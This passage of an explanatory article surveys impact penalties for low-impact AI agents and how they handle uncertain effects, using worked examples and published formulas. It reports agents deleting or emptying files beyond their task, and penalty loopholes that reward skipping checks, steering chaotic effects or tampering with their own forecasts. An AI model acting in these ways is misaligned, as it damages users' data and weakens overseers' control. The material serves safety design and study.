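# Expected, worst-case and variance penalties for low-impact agents that are unsure of their effects

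## Low-impact agents and the problem of uncertain effects

A low-impact agent is an artificial agent that maximises the value of its task minus a penalty for changing the world. The idea comes from AI safety research and is meant to protect against side effects, which are unrequested damage that an agent causes while pursuing its goal. The designer must decide what counts as a change, what to compare the changed world with, and how much weight to give the penalty. The agent also rarely knows what its action will do. At best it has a range of possible impacts and a probability for each, but the penalty has to be a single number, so the designer must also choose an aggregation rule to turn the range into that number. The rule may take the average impact, the spread, the worst case or something between these, and two otherwise identical agents can act quite differently under different rules.

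### A penalty in place of a list of prohibitions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that look harmless, such as filtering the spam in one email account. A weak system would sort messages. A very powerful one could also meet the goal by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is to write safety conditions into the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list has to grow with the system's power, and its authors have to think of everything. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to penalise large changes in general and leave the list unwritten. Their agent maximises

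U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They want u to have an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and R to have none. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of disruption.

The same form recurs in later work under other letters. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, write V − μP. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, choose the action with the highest U − λΔ, where Δ measures how far the action departs from a cautious default. With λ as the penalty weight, the agent picks the action a that maximises

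task value(a) − λ × penalty(a).

If λ is 1, one unit of penalty cancels one unit of task value. Choosing λ is itself hard, because a high value leaves the agent idle and a low value lets it cause damage.

The damage that current agents cause is a practical reason to want such a term. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier coding agents on 150 benign tasks. Each task had two hidden tests, one for completion and one for a specific kind of damage. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. One task called for a script that merges one file into another and can run repeatedly without merging the same text twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. The 37% figure is a poor guide to everyday work because the benchmark includes only tasks on which a weaker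 agent had already done the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates. Researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and elsewhere tested eleven models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and found changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change. These tasks also contain deliberate traps, so even 4.1% may overstate the rate in ordinary use.

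Developers see the same kind of fault in their own tests. In its July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI described carelessness with actions that could be destructive beyond the scope of the task, although misaligned behaviour in general stayed rare in absolute terms. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. All this is a reason to want some check on side effects, and a numerical penalty is one of several candidates.

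### Baseline and deviation

Impact is the size of the change that an action makes compared with a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the baseline and the measure of deviation from it as separate design choices. In their example, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The vase is intact in the baseline, so if the agent takes that path and breaks it, the deviation is one broken vase.

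Suppose the short path is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and breaking the vase counts as an impact of 5. With λ at 1, the short path scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour scores 9, so the agent takes the detour. Now suppose the agent can make an omelette worth 50, and breaking the eggs also counts as an impact of 5. Cooking scores 45 and leaving the eggs alone scores 0, so the agent breaks the eggs. It spares the vase but not the eggs, although nobody told it which breakage was acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however much it was worth.

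A poorly chosen baseline can create odd incentives. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has an incentive to undo or prevent changes made by other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before the diner can eat it. Comparing with the world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but can introduce another. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues get better behaviour by comparing with the world in which the agent skipped only its latest action.

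Even then, doing nothing may be a bad standard. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and spilling coffee on its passenger seems negligible compared with a crash. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026) proposes insuring agents one action at a time and comparing each action with a safe default for its kind. For deleting a database table, the default is to log the proposed deletion without running it. The insurance contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the operator cannot pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

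The measure of deviation can also be flawed. If it tracks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Two other measures respond to the size of the damage. Relative reachability penalizes making states harder to reach than under the baseline, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

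### Impact before the action

In the vase example, the agent knows that walking through will break the vase. Suppose instead that the short path runs close beside the vase, and the agent may or may not brush against it. The impact will be 5 or 0, but nobody can know which until the agent has walked past, when it is too late for the penalty to affect the choice of path. When the agent chooses, impact is a random variable, with a probability for each possible value.

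The baseline is also uncertain. Naiff and Goel point out that in a stochastic world, the state that would have followed from inaction is a random variable. For example, a cat might have knocked the vase over even if the agent had done nothing. They add that an agent predicts the outcomes of both acting and doing nothing with its own world model, its hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and that any such model is imperfect.

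An action can count as low impact when judged in advance but high impact when judged in hindsight. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots rather than biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice wins. In hindsight, the apricots had an enormous effect. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many small things could have swung such a close vote and nobody could have predicted which way. On their view, impact depends on the change that one could foresee, given that the AI is running. Chen also defines side effects in terms of probabilities. An action has a side effect if it changes the probability distribution of some designated part of the outside world, relative to doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely and quickly reverse the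 change by itself.

A poor result is therefore weak evidence that the agent chose badly, and a clean result is weak evidence that it chose well. One has to look at the distribution the agent faced and at what its penalty made of that distribution. Write V(a) for the task value of action a, I(a) for its uncertain impact, and ρ for the aggregation rule. The agent maximises

V(a) − λ · ρ(I(a)).

When an impact is certain, its average and worst case are equal, so simple examples with vases can omit ρ.

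### Chance in the world and doubt about the model

A probability of damage can come from chance in the world or from the agent's uncertainty about which world model is right. Suppose an agent is about to delete a directory on a shared server. Another user may happen to start a job that reads from the directory while the deletion runs, and the agent may be unable to predict this chance event even if it understands the server perfectly. Alternatively, the directory may look like a disposable cache but actually be a link to live data. What the directory is has already been settled, so here the agent is uncertain about which world model is right.

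TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an accident of the second sort, based on a developer's account on Reddit. The developer had told an AI coding agent to do eleven repair jobs on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live files. The agent treated them as folders, followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Chance played little part, since the same clean-up would have destroyed the files every time, and checking where the junctions pointed would have revealed the danger beforehand.

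Investigation can thus reduce doubt about the model, but not pure chance. The two also have different effects when the agent repeats an action. If each deletion carries an independent chance of harm, a long run of deletions will probably include a few harmful ones. If the risk instead comes from a mistaken belief about how all such directories work, the deletions may all be harmful or all be harmless.

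For a single action, uncertainty about which world model is correct can give the same probability of harm as chance within a known model. An agent that can assign a probability to each of its world models can combine their predictions into one distribution. Suppose it assigns 0.01 to a model in which the deletion goes wrong one time in ten, and 0.99 to a model in which the deletion is always harmless. The overall probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. This is the same as for an agent that knows the server perfectly but faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm.

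Sometimes the agent has several models it cannot rule out and no defensible weights for them. It then cannot compute an overall average, but it can still find the model that gives the largest impact. Chen separates uncertainty within a model from uncertainty about which model is right. Within each model, the loss is a random variable, and a risk measure turns it into a number. Chen assigns no probabilities across the admissible models, and scores an irreversible action by the most it adds to the risk of the safe default under any of them. The junction accident points to a harder case, in which the true state of affairs may be missing from all of the agent's models, and no aggregation rule can account for an outcome the agent has not listed.

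### Four ways to free disk space

To compare the rules, suppose an agent has to free disk space on a shared server. Impact is the number of hours other people would have to work to repair the result, and the baseline is the server as it would have been if the agent had left it alone. The agent has four options.

| Option | What the agent does | Task value | Impact (hours of repair) |
|---|---|---:|---|
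| Do nothing | Leaves the disk as it is | 0 | 0 for certain |
| Archive | Moves old files to slower storage | 10 | 2 for certain |
| Delete | Removes what looks like an unused cache | 12 | 0 with probability 0.999; 1,000 with probability 0.001 |
| Reinstall | Wipes the server and sets it up afresh | 13 | 50 for certain |

The penalty weight λ is 1 unless stated otherwise, so an hour of repair offsets one unit of task value. "Do nothing" has zero impact by definition, even if the disk later fills up and people's jobs fail. That loss is reflected in its task value of 0. The task values are certain, so the impact of "Delete" is the only uncertain quantity in the table.

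The scenario resembles real incidents. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports a developer's claim that Google's coding tool misread a command to clear a cache and erased an entire drive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged file systems or leaked data from them. Of these, 39% involved deletions, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, and 29% took substantial effort to fix. The collection doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate the probability in the third row of the table. That probability, 0.001, is an assumption, as is the figure of 1,000 hours. The example also optimistically assumes that the agent knows both values correctly.

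Three summaries of an uncertain impact come up constantly. If the possible impacts are x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then:

- The expected impact is the average of the possible impacts, each weighted by its probability: E[I] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …
- The variance is the expected squared distance from that average, E[(I − E[I])²]. Here its unit is squared hours.
- The worst-case impact is the largest x in a stated set of outcomes or world models, whatever its probability.

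"Delete" would score 12 − 0 = 12 if the agent knew that the directory was a real cache, and 12 − 1,000 = −988 if it knew that the directory led to live data. The agent does not know which is true but has to act on one score, so it needs a rule for turning an impact that is almost certainly 0 but might be 1,000 into a single number for the penalty. Adjusting λ does not replace this aggregation rule, because λ only multiplies the number the rule produces.

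## Defining the uncertain impact and where to take the average

An aggregation rule needs a list of possible impacts, so the designer must first specify how the agent produces that list. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent can average the possible outcomes and then compare the result with the baseline, or compare each outcome with the baseline and then average the impacts. People call both results "expected impact", but they can differ completely.

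### Change in the average and average change

Suppose an agent measures an action's impact by how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue some other goal, as attainable utility preservation (AUP) does. Let g₀ be that ability under the baseline, and let G be that ability after the action. Suppose g₀ is 10, and G is equally likely to be 20 or 0.

If the agent averages first, the average of G is 10, and the impact is

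|E[G] − g₀| = |10 − 10| = 0.

If it compares first, the distance from 10 is 10 in both cases, and the impact is

E|G − g₀| = ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10.

The first quantity is the change in the average and the second is the average change. The change in the average is never larger than the average change, because gains and losses cancel in it. The gap between them is exactly twice the smaller of the expected gain and the expected loss. Here both are 5, so the gap is 10. If an action can only do damage, the expected gain is 0 and the two quantities are equal. Hours of repair cannot be negative, so the agent gets the same result from either quantity for the four ways to free disk space.

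Where the designer takes the average does matter when the same deletion is measured through a goal. Say a colleague can run 1,000 simulations a month on the server. If the directory is a real cache, deleting it frees enough space for one more. If it leads to live data, the colleague can run only 1. The average after deletion is 0.999 × 1,001 + 0.001 × 1 = 1,000, so the change in the average is 0, because the almost certain gain of one simulation cancels the improbable loss of 999. The average size of the change is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 999 = 1.998. These numbers are chosen to balance exactly, but any likely small improvement will offset part of a rare loss in the same way.

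Averaging first also reduces the distribution of impacts to a single number, |E[G] − g₀|, so a worst-case rule and a tail average both return that same number. For the gamble between 20 and 0, the worst case is 10 if the agent compares first and 0 if it averages first. A designer who wants any rule other than the plain average over chance outcomes therefore has to compute |G − g₀| separately for each outcome.

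When an agent is unsure which world model is correct, the impact it measures can depend on whether it merges the models first. Suppose the baseline is 10, one model predicts 20 for certain, and another predicts 0 for certain. An agent that keeps the models separate finds a change of 10 under each, so the worst case across models is 10. An agent that merges the models with a weight of ½ each gets an average of 10 and therefore a change of 0.

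The average change has its own drawback when the baseline is also uncertain, because it needs a rule for pairing the outcomes of acting with the outcomes of doing nothing. The change in the average needs only two averages, one for acting and one for doing nothing. Suppose the cat has an even chance of knocking over the vase, whatever the agent does. If the agent assumes the cat behaves the same way in both worlds, the vase ends up the same in both and the impact is 0. If it samples the cat's behaviour separately for each world, the vases differ half the time, and the agent is penalized for what the cat did.

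### Where the published formulas take the average

Armstrong and Levinstein compare futures in which their AI is switched on with futures in which the signal to switch it on fails. They describe each future by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and put all futures with the same values into one cell. Their first penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell c:

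R = max over c of |P(c | on) − P(c | off)|

The "max" ranges over descriptions of the world, so it is not a worst-case rule over chance outcomes. The probabilities already average over chance, because a probability is the average of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Comparing probabilities is still much finer than using |E[G] − g₀|. If the level of the goal is one of the variables, the gamble lowers the probability of "exactly 10" from 1 to 0, and R is 1. The outcomes 20 and 0 fall in different cells, so they cannot cancel.

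R can stay small even when an AI changes the future a lot, if the change is spread over many cells. Suppose a million cells are equally likely, and the AI rules out half of them and doubles the probability of the rest. Each cell's probability changes by only one in a million. R becomes large when an AI forces the future into one narrow state, which is the danger Armstrong and Levinstein mostly have in mind. They allow that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

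Their second penalty is the largest difference in expected utility:

R = max over u and S of |E(u | S, on) − E(u | S, off)|

Here u ranges over a large set of utility functions and S over sets of facts about the world. Whether a gamble cancels out depends on which facts are listed. If none of them bears on what the directory contains, the formula gives 0 in the simulation example, as before. If the list includes "the directory leads to live data", the formula compares acting and not acting given that fact, and the difference is 999 simulations, however improbable the fact is. With a rich list of facts, this penalty is close to a worst-case rule.

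A third version moves part of the average outside:

R = E′ |P(e | on) − P(e | off)|

P is now the probability assigned by an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, which examines the traces left perhaps fifty years later, and e is an event among those traces. E′ is the AI's estimate of what that predictor would conclude. Suppose the event has probability ½ if the AI stays off, and the AI thinks its own activity will make the event either certain or impossible but cannot tell which. The AI itself would give the event probability ½ whether it is on or off, but the predictor would find a change of ½ either way, so R is ½. The trouble, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, is that such a predictor might always be able to detect that the AI had existed, however little it did. They suggest instead measuring how much of the data the predictor would need before that data was ten times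 as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The less data it needs, the larger the impact.

AUP averages first. Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, sets the penalty at

Σ over u of 2^(−ℓ(u)) × |E[Q_u after inaction] − E[Q_u after action]|

where Q_u is the best expected score on goal u that the agent could still reach, and ℓ(u) is the length of the goal's description, so that simple goals count for more. Turner heads the definition "Change in Expected Attainable Utility", which is accurate. The plain-English gloss beside it asks how much we expect the action to change each attainable utility, and a reader could easily take that for the average change.

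In the later paper the average is harder to spot. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the penalty for action a in state s as

Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is doing nothing and i runs over the auxiliary goals. The formula contains no E, but the Q-value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted average, over possible next states, of the best the agent can do from there. Leave aside the immediate reward and the discounting, and an action that leads to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0 has a Q-value of 10. If doing nothing is also worth 10, the penalty is 0. Overman and Bayati still define the measure as a distance between Q-values in 2026, so this form remains in current use.

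Summing over goals gives some protection, because a gamble that leaves the average of one goal unchanged may shift the average of another. For example, if a goal is worth 1 when the level reaches 15 and 0 otherwise, the gamble between 20 and 0 raises its average from 0 to ½. The 2018 version sums over every computable goal, so almost any gamble will shift the average of some goal, though perhaps one with a tiny weight. Turner also considers using a single auxiliary goal, which removes this protection. By default, Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random, and they found that as few as five could prevent side effects. But their experiments are poor evidence about gambles, because they set the learning rate to 1. Each new sample therefore overwrote the previous estimate, which gives stable Q-values only where an action always has the same result.

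Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world. Such an agent has a belief b, which is a probability distribution over states, and the penalty compares the belief before the action with the belief b′ after it:

(1/k) × Σ over i of |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|

where k is the number of auxiliary goals and each u_i lies between 0 and 1. Ignorance about the present state now goes into the average along with chance. One of the goals can be whether the agent's off-switch works. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the switch is connected, and its action reverses the connection. A live switch goes dead, or a dead one comes alive. The agent's belief is 50% before and 50% after, so the penalty is 0, although the action has certainly changed the switch. Nayebi does not rely on this term alone. The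 design ranks deference to a human above it, so the agent would have to propose the action and wait for approval. The formula can also err the other way. If the human's reply tells the agent something new about the world, the belief moves and the agent pays a penalty for learning.

Relative reachability puts the average in two places at once. At each step, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a multiple of d(s; s′), where s is the state in which the agent actually lands and s′ is the baseline state. The agent maximises its expected total, so for the immediate transition it compares first and averages afterwards. The distance itself is

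d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

and R(s; x), in its simplest form, is the probability of ever getting from s to x under the best policy. For later chance events, then, the agent averages first.

The same gamble can therefore receive different penalties depending on when it is resolved. Suppose the agent could reach a state x with probability ½ from the baseline. One action immediately makes x either certain or impossible to reach, with equal probability. The formula counts only losses, so x contributes 0 in the good case and ½ in the bad one, or ¼ on average. A second action leads to an intermediate state, and the same gamble is resolved one step later. From the intermediate state x is still reachable with probability ½, so it contributes 0. With the stepwise baseline, the next comparison starts from the intermediate state. If the agent assumes the same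 random outcome with and without its next action, the penalty is 0 there too, so delaying the gamble by one step removes the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments could not have shown this, because their method of estimating reachability assumes a deterministic world.

Their paper also contains its own version of the attainable utility measure, |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)| averaged over reward functions r, where V_r is the value of a state. This penalty is calculated for the state the agent reaches, so a gamble between 20 and 0 that resolves immediately receives an average penalty of 10. The same gamble receives a penalty of 0 under Turner and colleagues' formula, which is calculated for the action. Anyone reviewing a design described as AUP has to check which version it uses.

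### Why let unpredictable effects cancel

Armstrong and Levinstein had a reason to average first, even though the coin toss and the off-switch may make it look like a mistake. Physically, everything an AI does or fails to do changes the whole future, if only by moving particles, and chaotic processes such as the weather enlarge these differences. A penalty on every difference would forbid everything, so they count only foreseeable changes.

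Armstrong and Levinstein's breakfast example shows the benefit of averaging over outcomes before comparing worlds. In a simple version, Alice has an even chance of winning whether the capricious voter eats apricots or biscuits, so the choice of breakfast changes no probabilities and its impact is 0. If we instead compared individual outcomes, drawing the voter's mood independently in each world, the apricot and biscuit worlds would elect different people half the time. A penalty on that difference would deter the agent from making breakfast. An AI's limited foresight brings Alice's chances under the two breakfasts closer together, which Armstrong and Levinstein consider an advantage because it helps separate small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones.

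The verdict on the breakfast is still open to doubt. An agent that decides many close calls can have a large influence on the world, even if each call could have gone either way without it. If the agent has a slight idea of which breakfast favours Alice, it might move her chance from 0.49 to 0.51. That is a change of only 0.02, but over a thousand such decisions the agent would tip about twenty outcomes the way it likes. The verdict is safest if the agent can't predict the voter, as Armstrong and Levinstein stipulate. If the agent knows that biscuits would elect Bob, their formula gives the breakfast a high impact.

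The strongest argument for averaging first comes from cases in which the agent could steer the chaotic effects of its actions. For example, an agent that has to cool a data centre will disturb the atmosphere and change where hurricanes land, whatever it does. It could cool the building in the ordinary way or direct the hurricanes at industrial regions, whose emissions warm the planet and make the data centre harder to cool. The number of hurricanes is the same in both cases.

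For example, suppose ten hurricanes each season strike ten different towns, chosen at random from 500. Ordinary cooling replaces those ten towns with another random ten. Two random sets of ten share 0.2 towns on average, so the average number of towns whose fate differs from the baseline is 10 + 10 − 2 × 0.2 = 19.6. Steering replaces the random ten with a chosen ten, which also share 0.2 towns with the baseline set on average, so the average change is again 19.6. No value of λ can therefore make the penalty deter steering without deterring ordinary cooling equally.

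Averaging first distinguishes steering from ordinary cooling. Under ordinary cooling, each town's probability of a strike stays at 0.02, so the total change is 0. Under steering, the probability rises from 0.02 to 1 for ten towns and falls from 0.02 to 0 for the other 490, so the total change is 10 × 0.98 + 490 × 0.02 = 19.6.

| Case | Change in the average | Average change | Largest change in a cell's probability |
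|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A goal at 10 moves to 20 or 0 with equal chance | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Ordinary cooling: hurricanes land at random elsewhere | 0 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Steering: hurricanes strike ten chosen towns | 19.6 | 19.6 | almost 1 |

The last column uses Armstrong and Levinstein's first penalty, with each complete pattern of strikes as one cell. Only this column gives ordinary cooling a 0 and the other two cases a high figure. However, the penalty ignores the size of a change, so moving the goal from 10 to 11 for certain would also score 1.

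*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that compares the state it reaches with the baseline state in a chaotic environment, where every action carries a heavy penalty. The agent does nothing unless the penalty weight λ is small, but a λ small enough to let it work may make the penalty too weak to prevent real side effects. The paper adds that this matters mainly when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving about. If it is sensitive only to unusual ones, such as firing onboard weapons, the agent can still do its job.

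They also expect the problem to get worse for agents that are very good at prediction. Averaging first does not permanently avoid this, because it cancels only what the agent cannot foresee. An agent with a perfect weather model would know which towns the hurricanes strike if it cools the building and which they strike if it doesn't. It would have no uncertainty left to average over, so ordinary cooling would score about 20 instead of 0.

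### Poison and the choice of variables

If unpredictable effects cancel, an agent might be allowed to release a poison as long as nobody knows whom it will hurt. Suppose a leak into the water supply of a city of one million people will kill 100 of them at random. Each resident's probability of dying rises by 1 in 10,000, so a penalty equal to the largest such change for any one resident would be only 0.0001.

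The poison saves nobody, so nothing cancels the harm, but it changes each resident's chance of dying by only 0.0001. Adding these changes over all residents gives the expected number of extra deaths, 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. A variable for the total number of deaths works as well. If 10,000 people would have died that year anyway, its average rises to 10,100. So the objection defeats a penalty that uses only the largest change to any individual, and using a total answers it.

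The cell formula also requires the designer to choose the size of the cells. If the yearly death total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, the probability of any exact total hardly changes, but the probability of more than 10,050 deaths rises from about 0.31 to about 0.69. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that continuous variables need sensible binning, and in this example the choice of bins changes the measured impact by a factor of more than 100.

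The hurricane example instead needs variables for particular places. The number of hurricanes stays at ten wherever the agent steers them, so a penalty on totals would not detect the steering. A set of variables therefore needs both totals, to catch harm spread thinly over many people, and particulars, to catch harm that the agent directs. Even with both, the penalty would miss the poison if the agent also saved 100 random people by some other means, because neither the total number of deaths nor any resident's probability of dying would change. A variable for the amount of poison in the water would register the leak, but only if the designer had thought to include it.

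Chaos becomes a problem again if the variables are very fine, because the position of every air molecule depends on everything the agent does. Armstrong and Levinstein propose grouping states coarsely to avoid this. Lindner and colleagues see two limits to this approach. Chaos can also affect the coarse variables, as when a small disturbance ends up changing the weather. And an advanced agent may benefit from revising its own representation of the world, in which case the designer no longer controls how coarse it is.

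### Ignorance lowers the measured impact

If the measure averages over possible outcomes before taking the absolute change, an agent's uncertainty about the direction of its effect lowers the measured impact. Suppose an agent is about to open a valve. The plumbing already determines whether this will raise a goal's value from 10 to 20 or lower it to 0, so the actual change is 10 either way. The agent doesn't know which will happen and gives probability p to the rise. The average then changes by |20p − 10|, which is 0 at p = 0.5, 2 at p = 0.6, 8 at p = 0.9 and 10 at p = 1.

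This can give the agent a reason not to find out which way the pipes run. Suppose opening the valve is worth 5 to the task, λ is 1 and p is 0.5. If the agent opens the valve without looking, it scores 5 − 0 = 5. If it inspects the plumbing first, it will learn that opening the valve causes a change of 10, whichever way the pipes run. Opening the valve would then score 5 − 10 = −5, so the agent leaves it shut and scores 0. The free inspection has lowered its score by 5 points. In ordinary expected-utility reasoning, free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the agent can always ignore it. This fails here because the penalty depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens.

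This should worry a designer because a quick check is often the best protection against damage, as it would have been in the accident with the Windows junctions. Nothing suggests that that agent had an impact penalty, but an agent that averaged first could have had an incentive to skip the check. It could also gain by carrying out its plans through processes too chaotic for it to follow, since effects it cannot trace add nothing to the penalty.

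A more capable agent might even tamper with its own forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates R with its own probability module, and ask what happens if it modifies that module. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its successors were too, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this fully reassuring.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner asks whether inaccurate models would allow high impact in practice and leans towards "not very likely", reasoning that an agent with a terrible model is unlikely to achieve anything large unless someone initially places it near the means of great impact. This is plausible for an agent that is bad at everything, but less comforting for a coding agent with write access to a disk, which can do nearly all of its work competently and still destroy live files because it is wrong about one fact.

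Moving the whole average outside would solve the valve problem but bring back the hurricane problem. A compromise is to average over chance within each world model before comparing with the baseline, so that random weather still cancels out, and then apply the aggregation rule to the impacts from the different models. For the valve, one model predicts a rise of 10 and the other a fall of 10, so the measured impact is 10 whatever p is, and inspecting the plumbing no longer raises the penalty. Ordinary cooling still scores 0, as long as every model treats the hurricanes' paths as random.

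Somebody then has to decide which uncertainties count as chance and which as doubt about the model. If the agent decides, it can classify its uncertainty about the plumbing as chance and bring its penalty back to 0. The designer can instead fix the division in advance, for example by requiring separate models for anything that an available check would settle. Uncertainty about what is inside a directory would then count as doubt about the model, while uncertainty about next month's weather would count as chance until forecasts improve enough to settle it.

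## Penalising the expected impact

Most published low-impact agents penalise the average. On the server, both meanings of "expected impact" give the same number. With λ at 1, the four options score as follows.

| Option | Task value | Expected impact (hours) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Delete | 12 | 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 11 |
| Reinstall | 13 | 50 | −37 |

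The agent chooses to delete. A one-in-a-thousand chance that other people lose 1,000 hours adds one hour to the penalty, half as much as the certain loss from archiving. Only the product of probability and size matters, so the penalty for one certain hour is the same as for a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million hours, which is about 500 years of one person's work. The agent would archive only if the disaster were more than four times as likely or more than four times as large.

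This choice is sensible if every hour of repair does equal harm. If accidents are independent, a company with thousands of such servers would lose about one hour per deletion, compared with two per archive. But a small team with one server could lose its main customer during a 1,000-hour repair, which is also half a year of somebody's work. The team may therefore consider it far more than 500 times as bad as a two-hour repair.

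### Why no penalty weight leads to the archive

The obvious response is to raise λ. The scores then become:

- Reinstall: 13 − 50λ
- Delete: 12 − λ
- Archive: 10 − 2λ
- Do nothing: 0

The agent reinstalls the server when λ is below 1/49 (about 0.02), deletes when λ is between 1/49 and 12, and does nothing when λ is above 12. The archive scores higher than deletion only if 10 − 2λ > 12 − λ, which requires λ < −2, and a negative λ would reward the agent for causing damage.

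Deletion has a higher task value and a lower expected impact than the archive, so any rule that uses only these two numbers and favours more value and less impact ranks deletion higher. A ceiling on expected impact fails too. At 1.5 hours, for example, it allows deletion and forbids the archive. Overman and Bayati replace the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, which lets them guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. If the penalty were expected repair hours, recalibrating λ could only move the agent between reinstalling, deleting and doing nothing.

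Weighted sums can also miss options that no other option beats on both task value and expected impact. Suppose the agent could compress some files, with a task value of 5 and an impact that is certain to be half an hour. Compressing has a lower expected impact than deleting, but it scores higher only when λ exceeds 14, and by then doing nothing scores higher than either. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on agents with several objectives, explains that linear weights reach only the convex parts of the Pareto front, which is the set of options that no alternative beats on every objective. A ceiling of half an hour on expected impact would lead the agent to compress, but no ceiling on expected impact, whatever its level, would lead it to archive.

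### A cap on the impact scale

Suppose the designer counts everything above 100 hours as 100. The expected impact of deleting falls from 1 to 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and its score rises from 11 to 11.9. The other options stay below the cap and score as before, so the cap lowers the penalty only for the gamble. The agent also stops distinguishing between disasters, because losing 100 hours of work now carries the same penalty as losing a million.

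Some well-known penalties have a built-in maximum. Relative reachability averages the lost reachability over all states, so at each step it lies between 0 and 1. If every state is reachable under the baseline, an action that certainly cuts off 1% of them receives a penalty of 0.01. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting off all of them has an expected penalty of 0.001, a tenth as much.

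AUP's penalty also has a maximum. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, every goal's utility lies between 0 and 1, so no action can change the attainable score on any goal by more than 1, and Turner shows that the weighted sum of these changes is bounded too. The design then divides this sum by a multiple of the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, so a disaster can have a penalty of many units. Since the task utility is at most 1, the agent never takes an action whose expected penalty exceeds 1. But this limits only the average, so the agent will still accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 500-unit penalty, which has an expected penalty of 0.5, if the task gain is large enough.

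### Tests that miss the disaster

So far the agent has known the true probability of disaster. In practice it has to estimate that probability, often from simulated trials. If each of 1,000 trial deletions has an independent 0.001 chance of going wrong, the chance that none does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case the agent measures an average impact of 0, and deleting scores 12.

With the original numbers, this error doesn't change the agent's choice, because it would delete anyway. The error would matter if the disaster were ten times as large, at 10,000 hours. The true expected impact would then be 10 and deleting should score 2, so the agent should archive even by its own rule, but after 1,000 clean trials it would still delete.

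Running more trials improves the estimate, but the designer needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, and about 100,000 to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true average. No number of trials will help if the simulator leaves out the cause of the accident, such as a junction that points to live files.

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, describe a related dilemma for relative reachability and AUP, which both need a warm-up period to learn the quantities that the penalty uses. If the agent warms up in a development environment, it learns from a strict subset of the real world, and what it has learned may not carry over. If it warms up in the real world, nothing guarantees that it will avoid a catastrophe before the penalty works. Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments to test this argument, but it is especially strong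 for rare damage, because even a long warm-up may not include any.

### A search that favours underestimated plans

An agent that compares many plans is more likely to be wrong about the one it picks. Say it has ten clean-up plans, each worth 12 to the task and each with a 1% chance of a 1,000-hour disaster. Every plan has an expected impact of 10, so its true score is 12 − 10 = 2, which is worse than the archive's score of 8.

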